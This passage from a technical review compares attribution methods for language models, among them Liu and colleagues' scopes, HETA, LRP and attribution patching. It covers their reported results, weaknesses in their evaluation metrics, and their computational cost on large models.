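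Liu and colleagues report that their methods were significantly better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set. For each combination, they compared the best of their three methods with the better of two older ones, which favors their methods because there were more of them to choose from. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well even though neither uses information about which token the test will examine. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that most affect the whole distribution are usually also responsible for its most likely predictions. They also found high scores on the first few tokens of a text, which they attribute to attention sinks, early positions that attract attention whatever they contain.

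Pramanik and colleagues report much larger gains for HETA. It scored 9.9 with Llama-3.1 70B on a test that perturbs tokens according to their attributions, using texts where an irrelevant sentence separates two related words. Integrated Gradients scored 0.13, and the best of the other eight methods scored 1.55. HETA's token-masking component resembles this test, which may explain some of its lead.

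Their second test is hard to interpret. It scales all scores in a text to sum to 1, then subtracts the attribution on an irrelevant passage from the attribution on the passage with the answer. HETA's scores are never negative, so its result should not exceed 1, but the reported values reach 5.10. In addition, two language models rather than people chose the tokens that count as correct evidence.

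### Cost on large models

On one graphics processor, Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for a backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. Removing the tokens of a 10,000-token prompt one at a time would take 10,000 forward passes. Achtibat and colleagues did not test KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, on the language models because it would have required too much computation.

Backpropagation needs more memory because it uses values stored during the forward pass. Software can reduce this memory by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest. This takes a second forward pass, but memory then grows only with the square root of the number of layers. HETA needs considerably more computing resources. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Pramanik and colleagues computed second derivatives in only the last six layers.

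LRP also needs a rule for every operation in the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers left out the blocks between the attention layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the operations that the software records for backpropagation, so the rules don't have to be rewritten for each architecture. All of these methods require access to the model's weights, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use them.

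Attribution patching uses the same first-order approximation to score a model's internal components. It estimates the effect of replacing a component's value on one prompt with its value on another by multiplying the difference between the two values by the gradient at that component. This estimate also fails when a unit is saturated or when positive and negative effects cancel.
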